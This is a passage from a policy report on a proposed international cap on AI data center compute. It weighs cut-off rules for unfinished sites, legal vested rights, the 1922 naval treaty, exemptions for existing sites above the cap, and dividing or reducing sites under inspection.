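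### The stages of a project

A cut-off rule has to name the point at which a project counts as started or finished. The table lists seven possible points.

| Stage | How well outsiders can check it | How easily an owner can fake or rush it |
|---|---|---|
| Land bought | Fairly well, from deeds, though buyers may use affiliates | Very easily, by buying land without plans to build |
| Permit granted | Well where permits are online, poorly elsewhere | Easily, by applying early and for more than the site needs |
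| Ground broken | Very well, from free satellite images | Easily, with a few weeks of earthmoving |
| Shell finished | Very well, because roofs are visible | Hard to fake, but possible to rush |
| Power connected | Well for equipment, less well for whether it is switched on | Hard to fake; on-site generators can speed it up |
| Chips installed | Poorly without inspectors or delivery records | Easy to hide; chip supply limits the pace |
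| First workload | Fairly well, from heat, parked cars and company statements | Very easily, with a test job on one rack |

The early stages of a data center project cost little, so they are weak evidence that anyone will build it. Most of the large projects seeking power in Texas in August 2026, for example, cannot be real. They were asking the main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for 474 GW. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), that was more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of it was for data centers.

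A rule based on permits has to specify which permit, because a large site needs several and the order varies. At Abilene, Crusoe finished the first building's shell in December 2024 and applied for the air permit for the on-site power plant a month later, according to Cleanview. At Goodnight, a Texas Panhandle site it is developing with Google, Crusoe filed tax documents nine months before it cleared any land.

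Cleared land is easy to see but doesn't commit the owner to anything. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025. Microsoft's expansion site at Abilene was first meant for OpenAI and Oracle, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* mentions reported interest from Nvidia and Meta before Microsoft took it over. If an exemption stayed with the land, a company that missed the cut-off could buy a partly cleared site from one that had met it.

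A finished shell is much better evidence, but the building may not have started as an AI data center. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt. An owner could finish an ordinary server hall before the cut-off and fill it with AI chips afterwards.

The last two stages matter most for a cap on computing capacity and are the hardest for outsiders to observe. When Oracle announced that it had "delivered" six buildings at Abilene, Epoch AI had to assume this meant the chips were installed and ready to use. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a post by Oracle earlier in the year had led the analysts to move their date for 600 MW of facility power there from 1 April to late May. An error of that length could determine whether a building was exempt.

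### Four rules applied to four sites

On 1 January 2027, the four sites should be at very different stages:

- **Hyperion** has no chips running. Two buildings had finished roofs in April 2026, and Epoch AI dates the start of its 1.8 GW power supply to 1 December.
- **New Carlisle** has 818,000 H100e running and 14 more buildings at an early stage.
- **Stargate Abilene** is complete, at an estimated 1.019 million H100e.
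- **Goodnight** should just have opened its first building, with 124,000 H100e. All six were under construction in April 2026.

The next table gives each site's eventual size in millions of H100e under four possible rules. It uses Epoch AI's projections and assumes each site keeps any chips already running, since how to treat finished sites is a separate choice. For Goodnight, it uses the total of 2.01 million H100e from the building-by-building figures in Epoch AI's *Goodnight*, not the 2.28 million in the September dataset.

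| Site | Stop all work | Finish buildings already started | Finish, but install chips only up to the cap | Exempt anything with a permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | 0 | 4.14 | 1.00 | 4.14 |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 | 0.82–1.75 | 1.00 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Goodnight | 0.12 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 1.13–2.01 |
| Total | 1.96 | 7.99–8.92 | 4.02 | 7.11–8.92 |

Stopping all work keeps the total lowest but treats similar owners very differently. Oracle would keep a million H100e because it finished two months before the cap, while Meta would have none. Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt includes $12 billion for construction and $26 billion for computing equipment. A finished Hyperion would therefore include about $20 billion of construction, much of which Meta would already have spent. Epoch AI estimates that Goodnight's first building will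 open on 15 December 2026, three months after the date in a regulatory filing. A further delay of just over two weeks would leave the site with nothing.

If owners can finish the buildings they have started, the cap will have almost no effect on these sites, and small details of construction will determine how much capacity is allowed. Epoch AI reports visible foundations for several of New Carlisle's 14 new buildings in May 2026, but its entry for 3 June describes the same land as bare. The buildings would hold about 66,000 H100e each, so 928,000 H100e could depend on how many had foundations on the cut-off date. New images would settle this for a cut-off in January 2027, but not for a past date that fell between two good images.

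Under a permit exemption, Goodnight's size would depend on its on-site gas plant, which is to supply all the power for Buildings 5 and 6. Crusoe applied for the plant's air permit in January 2026, and regulators were still reviewing the application in September, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*. If Crusoe did not have the permit by the cut-off date, the site would be limited to about 1.13 million H100e, assuming the four larger buildings are equal in size. The ranges for Hyperion and New Carlisle are less certain, because the exemption might require local building permits, air permits or both.

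The most consistent of the four rules would let owners finish construction but install chips only up to the cap. Each unfinished site could reach the same size, and owners would keep some return on their investment. At New Carlisle, the owner could fill about three of the 14 new buildings. The main drawback is that sites would have spare capacity. With the chips Epoch AI expects at Hyperion, a million H100e would need about 394 MW, leaving over 1,200 MW of IT power unused. If the United States left the treaty, Meta could begin filling the empty halls at once. Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to install about 50,000 Nvidia processors in Abilene's first building, and a company could fill several buildings at the same time.

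The parties could reduce this risk by also limiting cooling equipment to what the permitted chips need. They could check this by satellite at Hyperion, where the cooling units are visible, but not at New Carlisle, where Amazon uses outside air. They would also have to revise the limit as chips became more efficient.

### What existing halts do to unfinished projects

Senator Sanders's moratorium bill would impose the strictest of these rules. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed", and "proceed" covers work already under way. The bill has no exemption for permitted projects, no compensation and no exception for making a half-built structure safe. It also doesn't define "upgrading", so owners could not be sure whether they could legally install chips in a finished hall. The Energy Department could refuse future permits to owners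 who broke the rules.

New York's S.9144 would freeze permits, which would affect unfinished projects unevenly. A developer with every permit it needs could keep building, while another that has finished a data center's shell might be unable to run the facility because it lacks one air permit.

Local halts usually apply to future projects. More than 100 communities had adopted moratoria by March 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and 12 states were considering statewide ones. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications, which leaves approved projects alone, according to a headline linked from DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank has a Stargate site, Epoch AI describes a ban on "future" data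 centers. A town worried about noise or water avoids lawsuits and gives up little by sparing approved projects, but a facility cap that spared them would exempt most of the capacity it was meant to prevent.

A halt on new data centers can leave large gaps, as it did in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. He called this a pause on all new data centers, but ERCOT said it could only stop connections of at least 75 MW. Smaller sites and those with their own power plants could continue (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Parts of the state are also outside ERCOT's grid. About 300 large projects faced possible delays (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026).

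The August order may not have applied to Goodnight at all. Cleanview places the connection for its first four buildings in the Southwest Power Pool, a different grid, and the other two don't need a grid connection. Baxtel, however, lists the site under ERCOT. On 21 September, Abbott extended the pause to state permits, which stopped approval of Goodnight's gas plant. The September order had no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). It stopped regulators from issuing permits but did not stop crews from working under permits they already had.

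In October, two advocacy groups noticed that construction permits for data centers were still getting through, even under the wider pause. The state's environmental regulator suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, which carries a Texas Tribune report. Reviews resumed in November. An international cap would need a working enforcement system before its cut-off date, including control over permits issued automatically.

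### Vested rights and compensation

American owners who had to stop building would probably sue. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a developer who has gone far enough with a lawful project can finish it under the old rules. States differ on how far is enough. In New York, a developer generally needs a valid permit, substantial construction and substantial spending before the rules change, as the state's highest court held in *Ellington Construction Corp. v. Zoning Board of Appeals* (1990). Texas protects developers much earlier, with a statute that generally holds local governments to the rules in force when the developer filed its first permit application.

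California's courts have been strict about when a developer gains a vested right to finish a project under the old rules. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a developer had spent over $2 million on grading, drains and other work for a housing project near the coast. The state's supreme court found no vested right because the developer had no building permits when a new coastal law took effect. By that standard, clearing land for an AI campus would not exempt its developer from a new cap.

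These doctrines mainly restrain state and local authorities. Congress could override them in a law implementing a treaty, but the Fifth Amendment would still require compensation if that law amounted to a taking of private property. Courts usually decide this with the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the owner's economic loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must normally compensate a landowner when a rule removes all economic use of the land.

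A temporary halt on construction is easier to defend in court than a permanent one. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The halt in the Sanders bill would last until Congress ended it, so that case would offer it less support.

The choice among the four rules would strongly affect these claims. If the government stopped all work at Hyperion, Meta could argue that it had lost nearly all the value of a project that was legal when it began. If Meta could install a million H100e, it would still have one of the largest AI sites now running, which would weaken its case. At Epoch AI's standard construction cost, the unused space and power at Hyperion and Goodnight would be worth about $20 billion. The government could pay some of that to win the owners'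 consent, even if no court required it. The chips would be a smaller problem because their owners could use or sell them elsewhere.

### Unfinished battleships in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best precedent for stopping expensive construction by agreement. When the treaty conference opened on 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by offering to scrap all 15 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time) that the United States was building. He said the country had already spent over $330 million on them, and some were more than 80% complete. He asked Japan and Britain to give up their own new ships too.

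The final treaty was less strict. The table shows what happened to the 15 American and seven Japanese ships on Hughes's list.

| Country | Ships | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Colorado, West Virginia | Completed as battleships in 1923 |
| United States | Washington | Stopped at about 76%, sunk as a target in 1924 |
| United States | Six South Dakota-class battleships, four Lexington-class battlecruisers | Scrapped |
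| United States | Lexington, Saratoga | Completed as aircraft carriers in 1927 |
| Japan | Mutsu | Kept as a battleship |
| Japan | Tosa | Used for weapons tests, sunk in 1925 |
| Japan | Akagi, Kaga | Completed as aircraft carriers |
| Japan | Amagi | Chosen for conversion, wrecked by the 1923 earthquake, scrapped |
| Japan | Atago, Takao | Scrapped |

The hardest dispute was over whether the Japanese battleship Mutsu was finished. Japan had commissioned it 19 days before the conference opened, partly with money from public donations, including from schoolchildren. Hughes counted it as unfinished, and Japan refused to give it up. The compromise let Japan keep Mutsu and scrap an older battleship instead. To restore the balance, it also made exceptions for four other battleships. The United States could finish Colorado and West Virginia, and Britain could build Nelson and Rodney, but both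 countries had to retire older ships in exchange.

The negotiators chose which ships each country could keep based on the total strength of each fleet, not on how close each ship was to completion. Washington was launched 11 weeks before West Virginia, but the US Navy sank Washington and finished West Virginia. The treaty listed the ships to be kept by name, so a country gained nothing from extra work on the others. According to standard ship lists, Japan began building Atago and Takao on 22 November and 19 December 1921, after Hughes had proposed scrapping both, and it still had to give them up.

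The battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga were roughly a quarter to a third complete when work stopped. The Washington Naval Treaty limited aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons, but it let each country convert up to two capital ships due to be scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The US Navy replaced the planned heavy gun turrets with a flight deck and hangars, and used a clause on protection against air and submarine attack to add about 3,000 tons per ship. The exception saved some of the money already spent, but it produced carriers larger than any the treaty allowed a country to build from scratch. Carriers proved more important than battleships in the Second World War.

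Negotiators of an AI treaty could also list sites by name. Only 16 known sites have or will have a million H100e, so the treaty could state what each owner may complete. That would avoid arguments about foundations and permits at the largest projects, and a general rule could cover any sites that analysts had missed. The comparison is limited because governments owned the warships, whereas private companies own most AI sites and could sue. Chips are also much easier to move or hide than a battleship's guns were.

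### The rush to beat a cut-off

If governments announce that projects under way on a future date will be exempt, owners have a reason to start early. At OpenAI's Milam site in Texas, foundation work began 14 weeks after land clearing, and steel framing was under way within six months, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. At Abilene, thousands of people worked around the clock to get the first two buildings running within 12 months of the start of vertical construction, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A year's notice would therefore give many projects time to pass any test based on cleared land or foundations, and a few time to pass one based on finished buildings.

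Texas may soon provide some evidence of whether developers rush to get permits before a moratorium. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January 2027. Developers therefore have about two months between the end of one pause and the possible start of another. Regulators issued at least one large permit early in that period, for SpaceX's planned $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. One permit doesn't show a rush, since regulators had a backlog to clear.

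A backdated cut-off is the cheapest way to discourage owners from rushing to build before a cap takes effect. If only work done before the first public proposal counts, owners gain nothing by starting early. This is practical because governments can use archived satellite images to check whether land was bare on a given date. The objection is that it penalizes owners for building when it was legal. Compensating them for money spent between the cut-off date and the treaty's start would answer that objection but bring back some of the incentive to rush. A fairer approach is to announce the cut-off date on the day it applies and pay only for commitments made before it.

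An immediate standstill would stop construction while governments negotiate. It would prevent a rush altogether, but it would also halt projects that would comply with the final cap. An owner that had borrowed $20 billion at 6% interest would pay $100 million a month in interest on a building it could not finish, and construction workers would lose their jobs. Because talks can last for years, a standstill should expire after a few months unless the parties renew it, and it should cover only projects planned to exceed the likely cap. It also has to cover every route to completion from the first day, since extending it later takes time. Texas, for example, needed seven weeks to extend its pause from grid connections to state permits.

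Limits on chip deliveries would let construction continue while keeping new sites from exceeding the cap. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use about three months after their sale, so the limits would have to start at least that long before the cap. The limits would favor companies that already have chips in storage. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, could also benefit if the limits covered only Nvidia's sales. Fair rules would have to count stored chips and cover every manufacturer, including Huawei.

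All these remedies depend on a reliable record of each project's status at the cut-off. Texas collected much of this information through a survey of more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked the developers of over 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, but by 3 December only six had indicated that they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought many were reluctant to reveal their exact locations and offered to publish only the county. Treaty inspectors would need the exact location, the stage of each building and the chips already delivered, so governments would have to require developers to declare this information before announcing the cap.

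## Should existing sites above the cap be allowed to keep running as they are?

If a cap of one million H100e took effect in January 2027, two running sites would be above it: Colossus 2, with 1.475 million, and Stargate Abilene, with 1.019 million. Governments could make the owners remove the excess or could exempt ("grandfather") the sites. Depending on the terms, an exempt site could have several times its present computing capacity after four years, or slightly less than it has now.

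### Four kinds of exemption

A full exemption would let an existing site keep expanding despite the cap. SpaceXAI, for example, could open the third building at Colossus 2 and then add more. Because the cap would block such growth elsewhere, owners would have a reason to concentrate new construction at exempt sites.

A freeze at installed compute would let the owner replace chips but not raise the site's total in H100e. A freeze at power capacity would let the owner install any chips the existing electricity supply could run. An expiring exemption would either end on a fixed date or bar the owner from replacing chips, so the site's compute would fall as they wore out. The table applies each rule to Colossus 2, using rates explained below.

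| Exemption | What the owner may do | Colossus 2 after four years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Expand the site and replace chips | No limit |
| Frozen at installed compute | Replace chips without raising the total | 1.475 million |
| Frozen at power capacity | Install any chips that 1,246 MW can run | 4.1–5.7 million |
| Expires as chips fail | Run the present chips until they fail | 1.05–1.38 million |
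| Expires after four years | Run the present site until then | At most 1 million |

### Replacing old chips with better ones

A power freeze would loosen over time in the same way as a cap in megawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures don't match. Growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about two years, the period given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), whereas doubling in 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. A 1 GW site with the chips now at Colossus 2 has 1.18 million H100e. After four years at each rate, it would have:

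1.18 million × 1.40⁴ = 4.5 million H100e

1.18 million × 1.29⁴ = 3.3 million H100e

Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, an improvement that falls between the two rates. Epoch AI thinks chip designers have already captured most of the easy gains from shorter number formats, so progress could slow. But even at the lower rate, Colossus 2 would have 4.1 million H100e, about as much as Meta plans for Hyperion.

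The owner would have to pay for the new chips, and Epoch AI's standard cost for computing equipment is $26 billion per gigawatt. Replacing only half of the old chips would still bring the 1 GW site to between 2.2 and 2.9 million H100e. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why owners replace chips when power is scarce. New chips can earn several times as much per kilowatt, and eventually the old ones aren't worth running. A power freeze would make power permanently scarce for exempt owners, giving them the same reason to replace their chips.

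Owners with inefficient chips could gain computing power immediately by replacing them. If Amazon adapted the cooling at New Carlisle, the site's 1,037 MW could run enough of the chips used at Colossus 2 to provide about 1.23 million H100 equivalents, 50% more than it has now.

If existing sites were frozen at their installed compute, better chips would reduce their electricity use instead of adding compute. After four years, Colossus 2 would need only 325 to 450 MW to provide its present 1.475 million H100e. If the treaty collapsed, the roughly 800 to 900 MW of unused power capacity would pose the same risk as empty halls at Hyperion.

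The number format could also create a loophole. Some AI work now uses 4-bit numbers, so if the treaty counted only 8-bit speed, an owner could switch to chips that were no faster at 8 bits but much faster at 4.

### How fast a site would shrink

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. Shilov, of Tom's Hardware, reported an unnamed Google architect's claim that heavily used chips last one to three years. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the claim to an anonymous investor's post. He suspects the claim came from a paid interview, which would have given the architect a reason to sound certain.

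Better evidence comes from Titan, a US government supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. According to Goedecke's account of a study of its failures, over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 60% in the highest positions to over 90% in the lowest. Newer chips draw more power and may be less durable. But Fortune (2025) mentions eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, and Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business as saying that the business had never retired an A100 server.

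If chips fail at a constant rate, and a share S of them survives for T years, the share left after t years is:

Share left = S^(t/T)

The table uses this formula for the two Titan figures and adds the Google architect's upper limit.

| Assumption | Share left after four years | Time for Colossus 2 to fall to 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 95% survive three years | 93% | 23 years |
| 60% survive six years | 71% | 4.6 years |
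| None survive three years | 0% | Under 3 years |

The pace in the first row is probably too slow, because equipment tends to fail more often as it ages. Even so, an exemption meant to fade away could last a decade or more.

Clusters break down far more often than their chips fail permanently. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives 56.6 hours as the longest average time between failures for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs. Meta restarted a training run on 992 A100s more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours. Many such failures interrupt a job without destroying a chip, so they are a poor guide to how fast a site would shrink.

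Spare chips could delay the shrinkage. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) projects, from two and a half years of error data on one system, that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cope with failures. An owner with 20% spares could lose a sixth of all its chips before the site's computing capacity fell. Losing that many would take more than ten years at the slowest rate in the table, so the count on the cut-off date would need to include spares.

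Chips usually stop being used for frontier training before they wear out. For five chip designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at publication. The range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Under a cap, owners might train on old chips for longer, because competitors could not build a site of the same size with newer chips.

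### Arguments for and against an exemption

An exemption would make a cap much easier for owners to accept, and governments would probably not have to compensate them. The two sites above one million H100e represent about $78 billion in capital. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies also use them to serve customers, who would notice if much of the capacity disappeared. Together the sites exceed the cap by only about 494,000 H100e. Accepting that excess could be worthwhile if it secured a treaty before owners finished the much larger sites planned for 2028.

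Similar reasoning is common in environmental law. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) notes that adding pollution controls to an old plant often costs more than building them into a new one, and that changing the rules for existing plants seems unfair. The cost argument is weaker for AI sites, because an owner could comply by moving chips elsewhere.

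Stavins also gives a political explanation. Existing companies benefit from rules that make it expensive for competitors to enter the market, while politicians can protect current employers and put the cost on unbuilt factories. A facility cap that exempted existing sites would go further and forbid competitors from building an equally large site at any price. SpaceXAI could use Colossus 2 for training runs almost 50% larger than a new competitor could carry out at one site in the same time. It could also charge tenants more for capacity that no one else could legally offer.

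The most basic objection to an exemption is that it protects the sites the cap was meant to limit. If 1.475 million H100e is too dangerous at a new site, it is also too dangerous at an existing one. Supporters of an exemption could answer that the cap's main purpose is to stop further growth, but that argument holds only if exempt sites cannot grow. Owners of nearly finished sites would ask for the same treatment, as would governments whose companies had no site above the cap.

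### What happened to exempt power plants

American air-pollution law shows how long an exemption can last. In 1977, Congress introduced New Source Review, a permit process that in effect required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas. Existing boilers were exempt, which spared their owners a cost of $25 million to $150 million for a 100 MW boiler. Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years, but over 40% of the boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018 (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022, *Still your grandfather's boiler*).

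*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same study, estimated that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. It estimated that the extra sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage annually. The 2022 version had put the damage at up to $65 billion, so the delay in closures is much better established than the size of the damage.

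Stavins uses a simple model to explain the delay. Maintenance costs rise as a machine ages, and in a competitive market the owner retires it at the age T when they equal its net revenue:

C(T) = NR

Stricter rules make new machines more expensive, which raises what old ones can earn, so owners can afford to maintain them for longer. A facility cap could have the same effect on existing sites above it by making very large sites scarce.

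Keeping old equipment does not always do lasting harm. One study that Stavins reviews found that regulation had raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Another found that after the 1981 emission standards for new cars, drivers kept their old cars longer and carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years. By the sixth year, emissions had declined.

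Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm where equipment lasts a long time and newer equipment is much cleaner. An AI site combines chips that developers replace within several years with buildings and substations that can last for decades. An exemption for only the current chips would therefore work more like the rule for cars, while one attached to the site's power supply could last as long as those for coal plants.

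### Repair or modification?

An old power plant could lose its exemption if the owner made a "major modification" that increased emissions. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement did not count as modifications, but the line between the two was unclear. In 1999, the government began enforcement actions against utilities that had allegedly misrepresented upgrades and life-extension projects as routine work. The Center for Progressive Reform attributes the long lives of old plants partly to the EPA's broad reading of the routine-maintenance exception.

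*Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007) concerned how to measure an increase in emissions. Duke had replaced boiler parts so that old units could run for more hours. It argued that this was not a modification because emissions per hour had not risen. A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside. Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* describes the decision as a disguised attack on the grandfathering of old coal plants.

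Owners of exempt AI sites could have the same argument about chips. Nvidia made the A100 only from 2020 to 2024, so an owner with broken chips may eventually be unable to buy the same model. If installing a newer model counts as a repair, the site can grow with each replacement.

A very strict test may lead owners to avoid useful work that could end their exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced investment in old coal plants, but no discernible effect on how they operated. At an AI site, a strict test could discourage owners from improving security or installing monitoring equipment.

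### Extra time under the EU AI Act

*Article 111* of the European Union's AI Act gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that reached the market before 2 August 2025. Newer models had to comply from that 2025 date. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the delay as sensible because compliance takes time and effort. Under the guide's reading, a modified version also gets the extra time if both it and the original came out before August 2025. An old model that someone modifies later is harder to classify, as is an old site that installs new chips.

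The Act treats high-risk AI systems more like old power plants. Most systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Lawmakers originally set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, then changed it to the date the high-risk rules take effect, so any further delay to the rules would exempt more systems. A treaty could avoid this by keeping its cut-off date fixed even if the cap started late.

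The two-year delay is a useful precedent for a cap, but a site owner would have more to lose because a site above the cap would have to shrink. A company can usually bring an AI model into compliance without making it smaller.

### Conditions for a limited exemption

An exemption should preserve only the computing capacity that was running on the cut-off date. The treaty could name each exempt site and record its total computing capacity at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision, including spare chips. Owners could then replace chips with any model as long as neither total rose, so inspectors would not have to decide what counted as a repair. The site's power limit should also fall as owners install more efficient chips, to keep spare capacity from building up.

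The exemption also needs a fixed end date, because the evidence on chip lifetimes is too uncertain to rely on wear to end it. Dave Hamilton of the Sierra Club, quoted in Electricity Forum's *Should older power plants get a free pass?*, suggested a similar rule for coal plants, which would have to meet the standards for new plants once they reached a certain age. For AI sites, a four-year exemption would be close to the median time chips stay in frontier training. Owners would probably ask for six years, the lifespan that large cloud companies usually assumed for chips and servers before the AI boom, according to AFP (2025).

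Yearly reductions would be safer than a single deadline, which owners would lobby to postpone. To bring Colossus 2 down to one million H100e in four years, SpaceXAI would have to cut about 119,000 H100e a year, either by moving chips or by dividing the site. In return for the extra time, owners of exempt sites should have to admit inspectors from the first day. Anyone who buys an exempt site should get only the time left on its exemption.

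The length of the exemption would matter far more under a lower cap. Sites above 100,000 H100e had 87% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracked in June 2026. With a cap at that level, even a strict freeze would leave most known AI capacity in place until the exemptions ended, so an exemption of one or two years would be easier to justify than one of four.

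## Could sites above the cap be divided, reduced or converted?

Colossus 2 would exceed a cap of one million H100e by 475,000 H100e. SpaceXAI could divide the site by splitting its network into parts that each met the cap, or reduce it by removing chips. It could also convert the site, keeping all the chips but using them only for work the treaty allows, such as answering customers' requests. Division would be quick to carry out and to reverse. Removing the excess would take months, and conversion would require inspectors to tell what the chips were doing, which nobody can yet do reliably.

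### Dividing the network

With its present chips, Colossus 2 would have to be divided into two parts to meet a cap of one million H100e, or 15 to meet a cap of 100,000. At its August 2026 size of 1.11 million H100e, 12 parts would have been enough to meet the lower cap. A part with 100,000 H100e would contain about 40,000 processors in about 555 racks. Each of Abilene's eight buildings has about 127,000 H100e, which is over the lower cap, so Oracle would have to draw boundaries through its server halls.

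To divide a site, the owner would first assign every rack to one of the parts. Technicians would then remove the cables between the parts and give each part its own data storage and its own outside connection, which could carry only a limited amount of data. The chips, cooling and power supply would stay as they were.

Dividing a site would hinder training because, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every GPU has to share its results with all the others before the next training step can begin. Over a link of 25 Gbit/s, two parts of a site would need about 11 minutes to exchange one 16-bit number for each of a model's trillion weights, so these exchanges alone would take about two years in a run of 100,000 steps.

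Serving a model needs far less communication between machines. A thousand-word answer is about 48,000 bits of text, and a model takes about ten seconds to write it, so the same link could carry answers to about five million users at once. The largest models do not fit on one chip, but the fast links that connect the chips running one copy stay within a rack or a few neighboring racks, so dividing a site would leave them in place.

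The owner would therefore keep most of its income from serving models and lose mainly the ability to train very large ones, to a degree that depends on the cap. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. 100,000 of the chips used there equal about 250,000 H100e. If a site were divided into parts of 100,000 H100e, each part would need 10 to 15 months for the same run. Half of Colossus 2 could finish it in six to nine weeks, so dividing that site in two would barely restrict training at today's scale.

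Rewiring would also interrupt service. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for its capacity in Memphis, so each week offline would waste about $290 million worth.

Inspectors would have to work inside the buildings. They could compare the cabling with the owner's plans, seal the ducts between parts, put meters on the outside connections and return without notice. But the owner could quickly reconnect the parts if it expelled the inspectors. In 2024, xAI took Colossus 1 from 25,000 to 100,000 H100e in 22 days, and reconnecting installed machines should be faster. A reconnected Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about four days at half its peak speed.

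Cutting cables also doesn't change who owns the chips. Under a treaty that counted all of one owner's chips within 10 km as a single facility, Colossus 2 would still be one facility with 1.475 million H100e. SpaceXAI would have to sell some parts of the site to unrelated companies, or the treaty would need an exception for divided sites. An exception would be risky because developers can still train over slow links, with some loss of efficiency.

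### Building the limits into hardware

A division would be harder to undo if chips could communicate only within their own group. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, proposed such a mechanism, called the fixed set, in a January 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes mechanisms for limiting how people use American-designed chips, and the report's title refers to exempting such chips from export controls.

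*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed set of chips could work. A manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorize each chip to connect only with others in that pod, apart from a slow connection to the outside. A tamper-resistant component would certify each chip's identity, and the chips would check one another's identities cryptographically before exchanging data. Ideally, a chip would stop working if someone altered it.

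As an alternative to fixed pods, O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting all traffic leaving a chip and issuing decryption keys only for the permitted number of chips. This could suit AI sites better because operators often rearrange clusters and replace broken chips.

Neither mechanism is ready for a site like Colossus 2. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates limits built into chips as "speculative", but limits imposed by equipment outside the chips as feasible in the near term. Nvidia's H100 already has very fast links within a group of chips, but nothing in the chip enforces a low speed limit on links outside the group. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Dividing a site soon would therefore have to rely on cables, switches and inspectors.

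The effect of a bandwidth limit depends on whether it applies to each chip or to a whole part of the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces one proposal to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The proposal would restrict communication outside a pod to less than one gigabyte per second. A single link at that speed would take 33 minutes to send a trillion 16-bit numbers, but if 40,000 chips each had the same allowance, together they could send that data in a twentieth of a second. A limit per chip could isolate a small pod, but for parts as large as 100,000 H100e the treaty would have to limit each part's total traffic.

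### Removing chips

To meet a cap of one million H100e, SpaceXAI would have to remove about 190,000 processors (2,640 racks) from Colossus 2. Oracle would have to remove about 7,600 from Abilene. Technicians would shut down the racks, drain the coolant and disconnect them, while inspectors recorded the serial number of every processor removed.

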